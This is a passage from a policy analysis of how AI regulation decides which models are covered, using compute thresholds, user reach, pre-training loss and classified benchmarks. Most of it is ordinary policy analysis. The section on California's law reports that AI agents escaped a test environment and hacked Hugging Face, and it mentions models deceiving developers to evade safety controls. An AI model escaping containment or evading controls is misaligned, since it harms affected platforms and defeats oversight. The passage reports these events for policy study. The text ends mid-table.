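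The change in training methods that o1 represents has led to opposite conclusions about regulating companies. Caputo (2025) explains that focusing on large developers made sense while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, because regulators could track the resources and roughly predict the results. If progress comes from other methods, he argues, rules built on that assumption are at risk of failing. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same change as a reason to stop counting training compute and watch the companies instead. Their conclusion holds as long as the new methods are expensive to develop, and spending on experiments suggests they still are. Once the methods are public and cheap to repeat, a company's size will be a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

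## Usage data and case reports on societal integration

A company's revenue gives only a rough idea of how many people use its models. The most detailed proposal for counting users directly is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), another of the studies by outside experts for the European Commission's science service. In it, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues try to turn the AI Act's references to user numbers into something an authority could measure. They treat reach as one criterion among several and leave policymakers to decide whether it should bring models into the systemic-risk class.

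### Small biases and large audiences

Röttger and colleagues define a general-purpose model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it. A person interacts directly by giving the model an input that it responds to, such as a question typed into a chatbot or documents uploaded for analysis. Someone who only reads a model-written article or receives a decision based on AI analysis does not count. Including such indirect exposure would count every internet user toward each major model's reach, and the number would no longer help a regulator tell the models apart.

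One risk is that a biased chatbot gradually shifts its users' beliefs, because it influences what they read and frames subjects for them. Examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that treats American customs as normal everywhere. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects add up when millions of people use the same model.

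Suppose a model's slant changes the opinion of one user in 1,000 on a referendum question. That is 10 people if the model has 10,000 users, but 40,000 if it has 40 million, all pushed in the same direction. If the same 40 million people used twenty models with different slants, many of the shifts would cancel out. This is a reason to count each model's users separately instead of counting AI users in general.

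A compute threshold or a capability test could easily miss such a model, because it need not be advanced or misused to cause harm. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think it is almost certainly causing harm already. They don't measure how much any model has changed public opinion, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

### Joining the counts of many companies

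Under the proposal, any company that makes a model available to enough people would report its user numbers every month, whether or not it developed the model. A start-up that hosts Meta's Llama would report its own users, just as OpenAI would report the users of ChatGPT. For each model, the company would supply up to three figures:

- the number of registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an app or website;
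- the number of internet addresses from which unregistered visitors did the same;
- the number of users who sent more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model.

The researchers do not specify a value for N. They would set it above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, they count users instead of requests or access keys, because one customer can send many requests and hold several keys.

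The regulator has to combine API and interface figures to avoid undercounting a model's users. Suppose 3 million people in the EU use a developer's own chatbot each month, and 5,000 customers use the same model through its API. One of these customers runs a homework app with 2 million users, and the other 4,999 use the model only for themselves. The developer counts 5,000 API users, but about 2 million people use the model through the API, roughly 400 times as many. The developer's own reports add up to 3,005,000 users. Adding the homework company's 2 million raises the total to 5,005,000. The model would therefore exceed a trigger of 4 million users only if the regulator combined the two companies' figures.

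The joint total also counts the homework company itself as one API customer, which makes no practical difference. Counting people twice because they use both services is a bigger problem. If 30% of the homework app's users also use the chatbot, the total includes 600,000 people twice, and the true figure is about 4.4 million. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect, but here it would push the model over a trigger of 5 million. The companies could remove the duplicates only by comparing their customer lists, which would sacrifice a lot of privacy for a more exact number. It would be more sensible to treat totals near the trigger as undecided.

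The AI Act's systemic-risk category covers models, but people use products, so the figures must also be broken down by model. A chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If N is 5 and a person sends 20 messages in a month, three of them to the large model, that person counts as a user of the small model only. A company could also divide 12 million users among three slightly different versions so that none reaches 5 million. The authority would need a rule for when two versions count as the same model.

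### Two thresholds, and the data they need

Röttger and colleagues propose two user thresholds. A company would have to report once its general-purpose models together had more than a set number of users, probably in the thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of companies, and prefer it to a threshold based on staff or revenue because a small company can serve a great many people. The second threshold would apply to individual models and would probably be in the millions. Above it, a model's reach would be treated as contributing to systemic risk.

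The paper gives no exact numbers for the thresholds because nobody outside the companies knows how users are distributed. It proposes starting the reporting several months before officials fix the thresholds. They could then set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90% of all use or the 100 largest providers. This order is sensible, but the paper does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the reports.

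Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as download counts, which the California report mentions, "likes", news coverage and search volume, because these measure popularity and cannot show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month. A company may download a model once and use it to serve half a million people, while a programmer's automated test may download it 1,000 times without serving anyone. Closed models also have no public downloads to count.

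They reject surveys because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version answers them. Even if they knew, the authority would have to survey a large sample in every member state repeatedly, because a model's audience can change within months. Companies already track most of this information, so regular reports would cost them little once they had set up the system.

### ChatGPT and the 45-million-user threshold

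The EU already regulates some online services by their number of users. The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

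The user count used for the decision covers only ChatGPT's search feature. The first two counts in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives the count for the period to March 2026, and the latest count comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

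| Count of ChatGPT search users in the EU | Average monthly users |
|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these people are only some of ChatGPT's European users, since the chatbot answers many questions without searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unsettled how far the duties apply to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

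A count that decides legal duties also invites disputes over method. On 14 October 2026 the EU's General Court ruled on a challenge by Technius, which runs the website Stripchat. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the figures. Technius had reported about 31 million monthly users. It reached this number by removing the 49% of visitors who, by its calculation, looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the underlying figure already excluded such visitors, and used about 62 million:

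62 million × (1 − 0.49) ≈ 31.6 million

Technius later recalculated its figure as about 37 million. Two of the three figures are below the threshold and one is well above it. The Commission has never laid down a counting method, but the court upheld its approach and held that the later correction could not undo the decision. The court also rejected Google Trends as a check on the numbers because it records only Google searches and misses people who go directly to a site. The company can still appeal on points of law.

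The case shows that the choice of N, the number of requests that counts as use, could determine whether a model meets a usage trigger. The choice matters less for the most popular services. If OpenAI removed 49% of its latest count, about 95 million users would remain, still twice the 45 million threshold. But Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million users, and a reduction of 3.5% would have taken it below the threshold. If the first months of reporting revealed a gap between very popular models and the rest, a legislature could reduce such disputes by setting the trigger in that gap.

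### The delay before duties begin

Heim and Koessler's objection that user numbers arrive too late is partly right. OpenAI's six-month average for ChatGPT first exceeded 45 million users in the period ending September 2025, but the heavier duties begin about fifteen months after that period ended. Averaging over six months adds to the delay. Search engines must publish their figures only every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose would show growth sooner. Even a late duty can limit a slow shift in public opinion, though it can't limit the misuse of a stolen model.

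Delays are a bigger problem for rules about individual models than for rules about services. Between September 2025 and January 2027, OpenAI released several new models, including GPT-6 Astra. An authority that took fifteen months to classify a model by its reach might finish after most people had switched to a newer model. ChatGPT's designation stays with the service when OpenAI changes the model, and the Commission can withdraw the designation only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

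A service threshold, however, can miss a widely used model. Suppose thirty unrelated apps use the same model and each has 4 million users in the EU. None comes near the threshold of 45 million, but the model may reach up to 120 million people, or fewer if some people use several of the apps. A bias in the model would affect all these users. This is the strongest argument for counting users per model, and such a count depends on the joint reporting that Röttger and colleagues propose.

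### Open models and unsuitable duties

Use of open-weight models is harder to count because anyone can run a copy. Much of it still passes through companies that host the models, and those companies would have to report. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model on their own computers for personal use, because they do not expect there to be millions of them. That seems reasonable for now, but it would become less so if phones and laptops ran capable models as standard.

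A reporting threshold could also miss many users of small hosts. If the threshold were 1,000 users, for example, 2,000 companies with 900 users each would report nothing, though together they would serve 1.8 million people. A threshold that covers 90% of all AI use does not necessarily cover 90% of each model's use, and the missing 10% might be mostly open models on small companies' servers. The authority would also have to decide whether users of a fine-tuned copy count as users of the original model. If they do, the original developer could acquire duties because of copies it cannot change or withdraw.

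Another objection is that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties do not all suit harms such as political slant. One duty is to protect a model's parameters from theft, which does nothing about slant and makes no sense if the developer has published the parameters. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which explains how providers can meet these duties. The four kinds of risk it prioritises all come from advanced capabilities, and it lists discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. The researchers conclude that most of the duties are general enough to work anyway, because a provider can include tests for bias in the same report as its assessment of dangerous abilities.

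A provider could do this, as they say, but the draft gives it little reason to. The Digital Services Act is better suited to harms that come from a service's wide reach. It requires OpenAI to assess effects on elections, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights, and to pay for an outside audit each year. Approved researchers can request data to study these effects independently. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest studying, among other subjects, how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* observes that these duties do not correspond neatly to those in the AI Act, so a company may have to meet two partly overlapping sets of requirements.

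The reports that other large platforms have filed give some idea of what such duties achieve. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now consider generative AI across all the harms they assess. Google, for example, added risks from people who turn to AI while thinking about suicide, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Audits do not always change a company's behaviour. Pornhub's auditor found it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, and the company still refuses to introduce age checks across its site. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the documents do not establish whether users are safe.

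A reach criterion would therefore work better with its own duties, such as regular bias tests, access for researchers and notice of major changes in a model's behaviour. This would also ease two concerns raised by Röttger and colleagues, that a reach trigger would burden more companies and draw attention away from frontier dangers. However, an authority that judged whether a chatbot leaned to the left or right would still attract more controversy than one that tested it for knowledge of pathogens, and it would need different experts. The Commission opened an evaluation of the Digital Services Act on 4 December 2026 and may reconsider where the boundary between the two laws should lie. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the evaluation will cover the range of services in scope and the Act's interaction with other EU laws, and that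 the Commission hopes to finish by November 2027.

### What the adoption surveys can show

Official surveys show that AI use is growing quickly in Europe. The figures in the table come from national and European statistics offices and the European Central Bank. Eurostat's 2025 figure appears in The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations*, the German results in Headtopics' *Generative KI 2026*, and the Spanish results in El Destape's *El uso de IA generativa alcanza al 54,8% de la población*. Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, published its own figures in *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026). Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) summarises the European Central Bank's survey.

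| Place | Whom the share refers to | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | People aged 16 to 74 | 32.7% | Not yet published |
| Germany | People aged 16 to 74, use in the past three months | 32% | 42% |
| Spain | People aged 16 to 74, use in the past three months | 37.9% | 54.8% |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35.1% | 58.2% |
| Euro area | Employed people, use at least weekly | Not given | 44% |

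The rows cover different groups and periods, so they do not form a ranking. Latvia's percentage would be lower if it included people who never go online. Business use is also rising. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Across the EU, 20% of businesses used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

These data don't show which models people used. About 25.6 million people in Germany used generative AI, but they might all have used one model or been spread over fifty. A regulator with a trigger of 5 million users would need to know whether any single model had that many. The surveys cannot provide this information, for the reasons that led Röttger and colleagues to reject surveys as a measure of reach.

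Surveys and company counts are also hard to reconcile. The EU has roughly 330 million people aged 16 to 74, so Eurostat's 32.7% represents about 108 million users of generative AI in 2025. OpenAI's count for ChatGPT search alone was 120.4 million in the six months to September of that year. OpenAI may have counted some people twice because they used several devices, and some of its users were probably under 16. Some of the people surveyed may not have thought of a search answer as generative AI. OpenAI warns against relying on its figure for anything other than compliance with the Digital Services Act.

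Companies' publicity figures have the same limits. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but this is a worldwide count for a product that contains several models. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, citing Bloomberg, mentions more than 9 million paying business accounts in February 2026. Even if only one in fifty belonged to a company in the EU, there would be 180,000, far above the 10,000 business users at which the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market. The 10,000 threshold may separate niche models from popular ones, but it is unlikely to identify the few with the greatest reach.

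Surveys are more useful for setting a threshold than for applying it. If the share of people who use AI rises by ten percentage points a year, as it did in Germany, a threshold set at a fixed number of users will cover more models each year, even if none becomes more dangerous. An authority could use the surveys to decide whether to set the threshold as a share of the population or of all AI users.

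### Measuring how deeply people depend on a model

A user count gives equal weight to a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a doctor who relies on it for a diagnosis. Societal integration also includes how much people and institutions depend on a model and what happens when it fails. Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model used in infrastructure, health care or finance may pose a systemic risk however many users it has, but they do not study this.

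Frequency of use is the simplest sign of depth of integration. In the central bank's survey, about 18% of employed respondents used AI every day, or two-fifths of those who used it weekly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) similarly describes use as "deepening" because people return more often and for more kinds of task. But frequency is an imperfect guide to dependence, because someone might easily do without a tool they use every day, and a hospital may depend on one it uses only in emergencies.

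Breadth of use is another sign of integration. OpenAI sorts work-related messages into 165 activities from O*NET, a standard American list of occupational tasks. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that the ten most common activities accounted for 51.1% of these messages in an average country in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% in early 2025. People are using ChatGPT for a somewhat wider range of work. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so it misses much of the use a business might depend on.

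Financial law comes closer to measuring dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors designate critical technology suppliers to banks and insurers. Supervisors consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. The same questions would make sense for an AI model used in other essential services, but answering them requires judgement, so they would suit a designation procedure better than an automatic trigger.

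Suppose 3,000 staff use one model to decide which patients to see first at 40 hospitals that treat 2 million people a year. The model's reach is 3,000, because the patients never interact with it. If an update causes it to misjudge one patient in 200 and the staff do not notice, 10,000 people a year receive the wrong priority. A chatbot with 10 million casual users has more than 3,000 times the reach but may do far less harm.

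Rules for hospitals would cover most of this risk by requiring each one to test the model and keep a fallback. But a regulator that inspected the hospitals one at a time might not realise that all 40 depended on the same model and could fail on the same day. A depth criterion can add to rules on uses by capturing this shared dependence, which is a property of the model's place in the economy. The developer may not know what its customers do with the model, so the information would have to come from hospitals, banks and their supervisors. They could record which model each critical system uses and tell the AI authority when many systems rely on the same one.

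### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An automated system can cause grave harm with very little computation. The Dutch tax agency used a risk-profiling algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to van der Geest, the program analysed personal attributes such as dual nationality and income, and needed only modest computing power. It systematically discriminated against minorities and low-income families. The agency demanded money from people who did not owe it, families broke apart, and some of those wrongly accused killed themselves. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

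Van der Geest's opinion piece attributes most of this to the algorithm, but the algorithm could only flag families as suspicious. Officials decided how to treat them and pursued the debts. A more accurate algorithm would have reduced the injustice, but it would not have made harsh collection fair. This strengthens her broader point about institutions.

Adding a user count to the compute threshold would not have brought the algorithm into the regulated class, because it was not a general-purpose model. Its direct users were officials, and the families it harmed were exposed only indirectly, which Röttger and colleagues do not count. Lowering the trigger or counting indirect exposure would not solve the problem either, because a trigger low enough to cover a system that affects thousands of families would also cover almost every model in commercial use.

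The case therefore supports rules on uses instead of another trigger for models, as does van der Geest's example of a model that screens asylum applications. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits and who must repay them, although a simple enough program might fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A rule for such decisions can require the agency to justify using nationality as an input, compare its error rates for different groups, and let families contest a finding before anyone collects the money.

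## How the criteria fared with real models in 2025 and 2026

Compute thresholds depend on the assumption that the most capable models take the most compute to train. Several leading models broke this pattern in 2025 and 2026, while more and more ordinary models passed the older thresholds. In the same period, the US government adopted a trigger based on capability alone, and a draft federal bill combined a low compute threshold with a test of company size.

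### Leading models that used less compute

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models took roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI found GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

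GPT-5 was nevertheless clearly the better model, about one year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A regulator using pre-training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

Transformer gives two reasons for the change and treats both as temporary. The first is that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

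The finding does not show which legal thresholds GPT-5 crosses, because European and Californian law also count compute from later training and OpenAI has not published a total for either model. Both totals could be on the same side of 10^26 operations.

Anthropic gave more direct evidence on 4 December 2026. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms and said that outsiders overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

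McCandlish named no models and gave no totals or accounting method. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which European rules include if the data are private. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. However, McCandlish was arguing for a lower threshold that would cover more of his company's models, so he had little reason to understate their compute to avoid regulation.

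In the same forum thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. He had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. If his new guess is right, the old estimate was at least three times the true figure, and an official who relied on it would have wrongly placed these Opus models above California's threshold.

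Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much larger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). If "a few tens" means $30 million to $50 million, and 10^26 operations cost $139 million, the model took roughly 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European compute threshold but below the American ones. Adding a $100 million cost threshold as an alternative trigger would not have caught the model either.

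These gaps matter less for duties that apply to a whole company. Under California's SB 53, a developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer. If Mythos or Fable is above that figure, the law covers Anthropic. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the threshold, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Anthropic could therefore release a highly capable model trained with just under 10^26 operations without publishing that report.

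### Pre-training loss as a replacement for compute

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies compare models by pre-training loss, a model's prediction error on text it has not seen before. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's latest models below 0.8. Pachocki proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, but a legislature could also use it as a trigger for regulation.

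If a developer finds a way to reach the same pre-training loss with half the compute, its model could fall below a compute threshold but would still be covered by a threshold based on loss. However, pre-training loss does not reflect improvements made after pre-training, which produced much of the progress in 2025.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on the same day as McCandlish's statement. The table gives figures from his reply, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

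| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would apply only to GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. A capability cut-off of 140 would cover o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5. Kaplan found the same pattern among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

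Companies would also have to agree on how to calculate the loss. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the result depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models make the same total prediction error of 8 units on a passage. If one splits the passage into ten tokens and the other into eight, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring the error per character, on text that it keeps secret.

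Zvi also notes that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall noticeably again with GPT-5.3. The loss may therefore be more informative about the newest models than it was about those of 2024 and 2025. Regulators could use it alongside a capability score to identify a strong base model before its developer finishes post-training.

Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate the loss once regulation depended on it, and that a limit on pre-training might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unwanted ways. He prefers a combination of measures, including capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the capability scores itself, but the differences in the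 table are too large for small errors to change the argument.

### The Hugging Face hack and California's law

In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) instead cites the law's reporting requirement, which covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".

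Both could be true, because a developer has to report an incident only if the model is above the compute threshold and the event fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 or widening the definition would not have made the hack reportable if the other condition was still unmet. National Law Review's summary also lists incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, so another escape might qualify without injuring anyone.

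California has since concentrated on the duties. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like the recent hacks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations, issued on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. They also call for baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow. Taken literally, those standards would have no compute threshold, but legislators would probably have to exempt small companies somehow.

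### How many models will cross the thresholds

Over-inclusion is harder to observe because it depends on how many harmless models a law covers. The best available figures are in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, where Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models developers will have released above each threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
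|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | Not given | 14–16 a year | 6–35 a year |

Kumar and Manning begin with the world's total AI computing. One source suggests that it grows 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They give the first three times as much weight, which produces a growth rate of about 4.1-fold:

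(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assume that 40% of this computing goes into training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to serving users, running experiments and other work.

The forecast next divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, most of the compute went to the largest models. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and models within a factor of ten of that size used 90% of the year's total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The forecast assumes that similar proportions will continue.

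Finally, a program draws models at random within each size range until they have used up the compute allotted to that range. For instance, if the models in the top range for 2023 averaged 2 × 10^25 operations, the compute in that range would be enough for about six. The program repeats this with different assumptions about growth and about the largest model's share of the compute, which gives the ranges in the table.

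The forecast could be too low or too high. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, so the true count may be higher, especially for models well below the frontier. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify an existing model, and they could add to the number of regulated models. But neither Europe nor the United States would regulate every model in the count, because developers may offer some only in other countries, such as China.

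If leading companies choose smaller training runs, the news from Anthropic could mean fewer models above 10^26 operations than Kumar and Manning expect and more above 10^25. A developer with 5 × 10^26 operations available for training could make one model of that size, which would cross both thresholds, or ten models of 5 × 10^25, which would cross only the lower one.

Whether 165 models is too many depends on whether the law aims to cover the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger. A model far behind the leaders in 2028 may still be able to do things that worried legislators when they set the threshold.

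The threshold in the last row moves with the largest training run. The number of models it covers stays fairly stable because it depends on how the available compute is divided among developers, not on the total amount. If the largest model takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train one of that size, but if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. A regulator could plan its staffing for 14 to 16 new models a year much more easily than for a number that keeps rising.

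This moving threshold could have covered a manageable 14 to 16 models in a year and still missed some of the most capable ones, because efficient models can fall below it. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, so it would miss the same Claude models as the American state laws. The regulator would also need to know the compute of the largest model, which its developer may want to keep secret.

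### A classified benchmark as the trigger

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has US agencies create a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The order uses no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold (Federal Register, 2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

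The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the agencies 60 days, so the process was due at the start of August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the label is tied to a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to covered models before release.

A test of this kind can cover an efficient model that falls below every compute threshold, which is its main advantage over the state laws. It can also cover a model whose hacking ability comes mostly from post-training. But the order's test measures only cyber capability. It would miss a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and mediocre hacking skills, or a biased chatbot with 100 million users. The agencies also need a copy of a model, or access to one, before they can test it, so if a developer declines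 to cooperate, they may have to wait until release.

No NSA designation under this power appears to have become public by early December 2026, either because the agency has made none or because it has kept them secret. A stronger government intervention in June, before the benchmark was due, relied on export controls instead. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of the US restrictions, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them.

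Critics object to the secrecy and the choice of agency. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* complains that the government will measure companies' models with a "classified yardstick" and leave the final decision to one official. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this official runs an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Brianna Rosen of the think tank IAPS notes that the order does not explain which factors will decide a designation or how much the public will learn about them.

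Breaking Defense (2026) adds that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never hear about it. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, as saying the label "isn't voluntary at all".

A company cannot appeal an assessment it does not know about, and even if it knows the result, a secret test is hard to challenge. The European procedure is more open, with a right to request reassessment and a published list of models.

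Secrecy keeps hacking tests away from attackers and out of training data. It is tolerable while the label brings only voluntary arrangements, but would be much harder to defend if Congress attached fines or a release ban. The government could then at least publish the general criteria, tell each developer its result and the reasons for it, and let independent reviewers with security clearance hear appeals. De Mooy's proposal for a public screen followed by secret tests would also give developers some warning.

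### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

Other federal proposals keep compute as the trigger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require government testing of any model above 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. If McCandlish's account is accurate, this bill would have exempted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

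Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill among members of Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents. The government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

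This harm test determines when the government may stop a model, while the compute threshold and any size condition determine which companies have duties. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticizes the harm test as too high, since a model likely to kill only a few people would escape a ban. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the duties cover too many companies.

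Sacks objected on 17 October to a threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote in a post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold.

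McCandlish answered part of this four days later. He said that since June Anthropic had recommended the 10^25 threshold only for large developers, and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. His figures also weaken the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier models use fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks could miss them.

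The size condition matters more to start-ups than the compute threshold. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the condition in the policy framework that Anthropic published in June, on which the draft builds. A developer meets the condition only if it trains very large models and has more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft is private and may change, so the table's last column assumes that it keeps this condition and the 10^25 threshold. The developers in the table are invented, and the compute figure is for the largest model each has trained.

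| Developer | Largest model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory with $5 billion in AI revenue | 5 × 10^25 | Presumed in scope | Outside | Covered |
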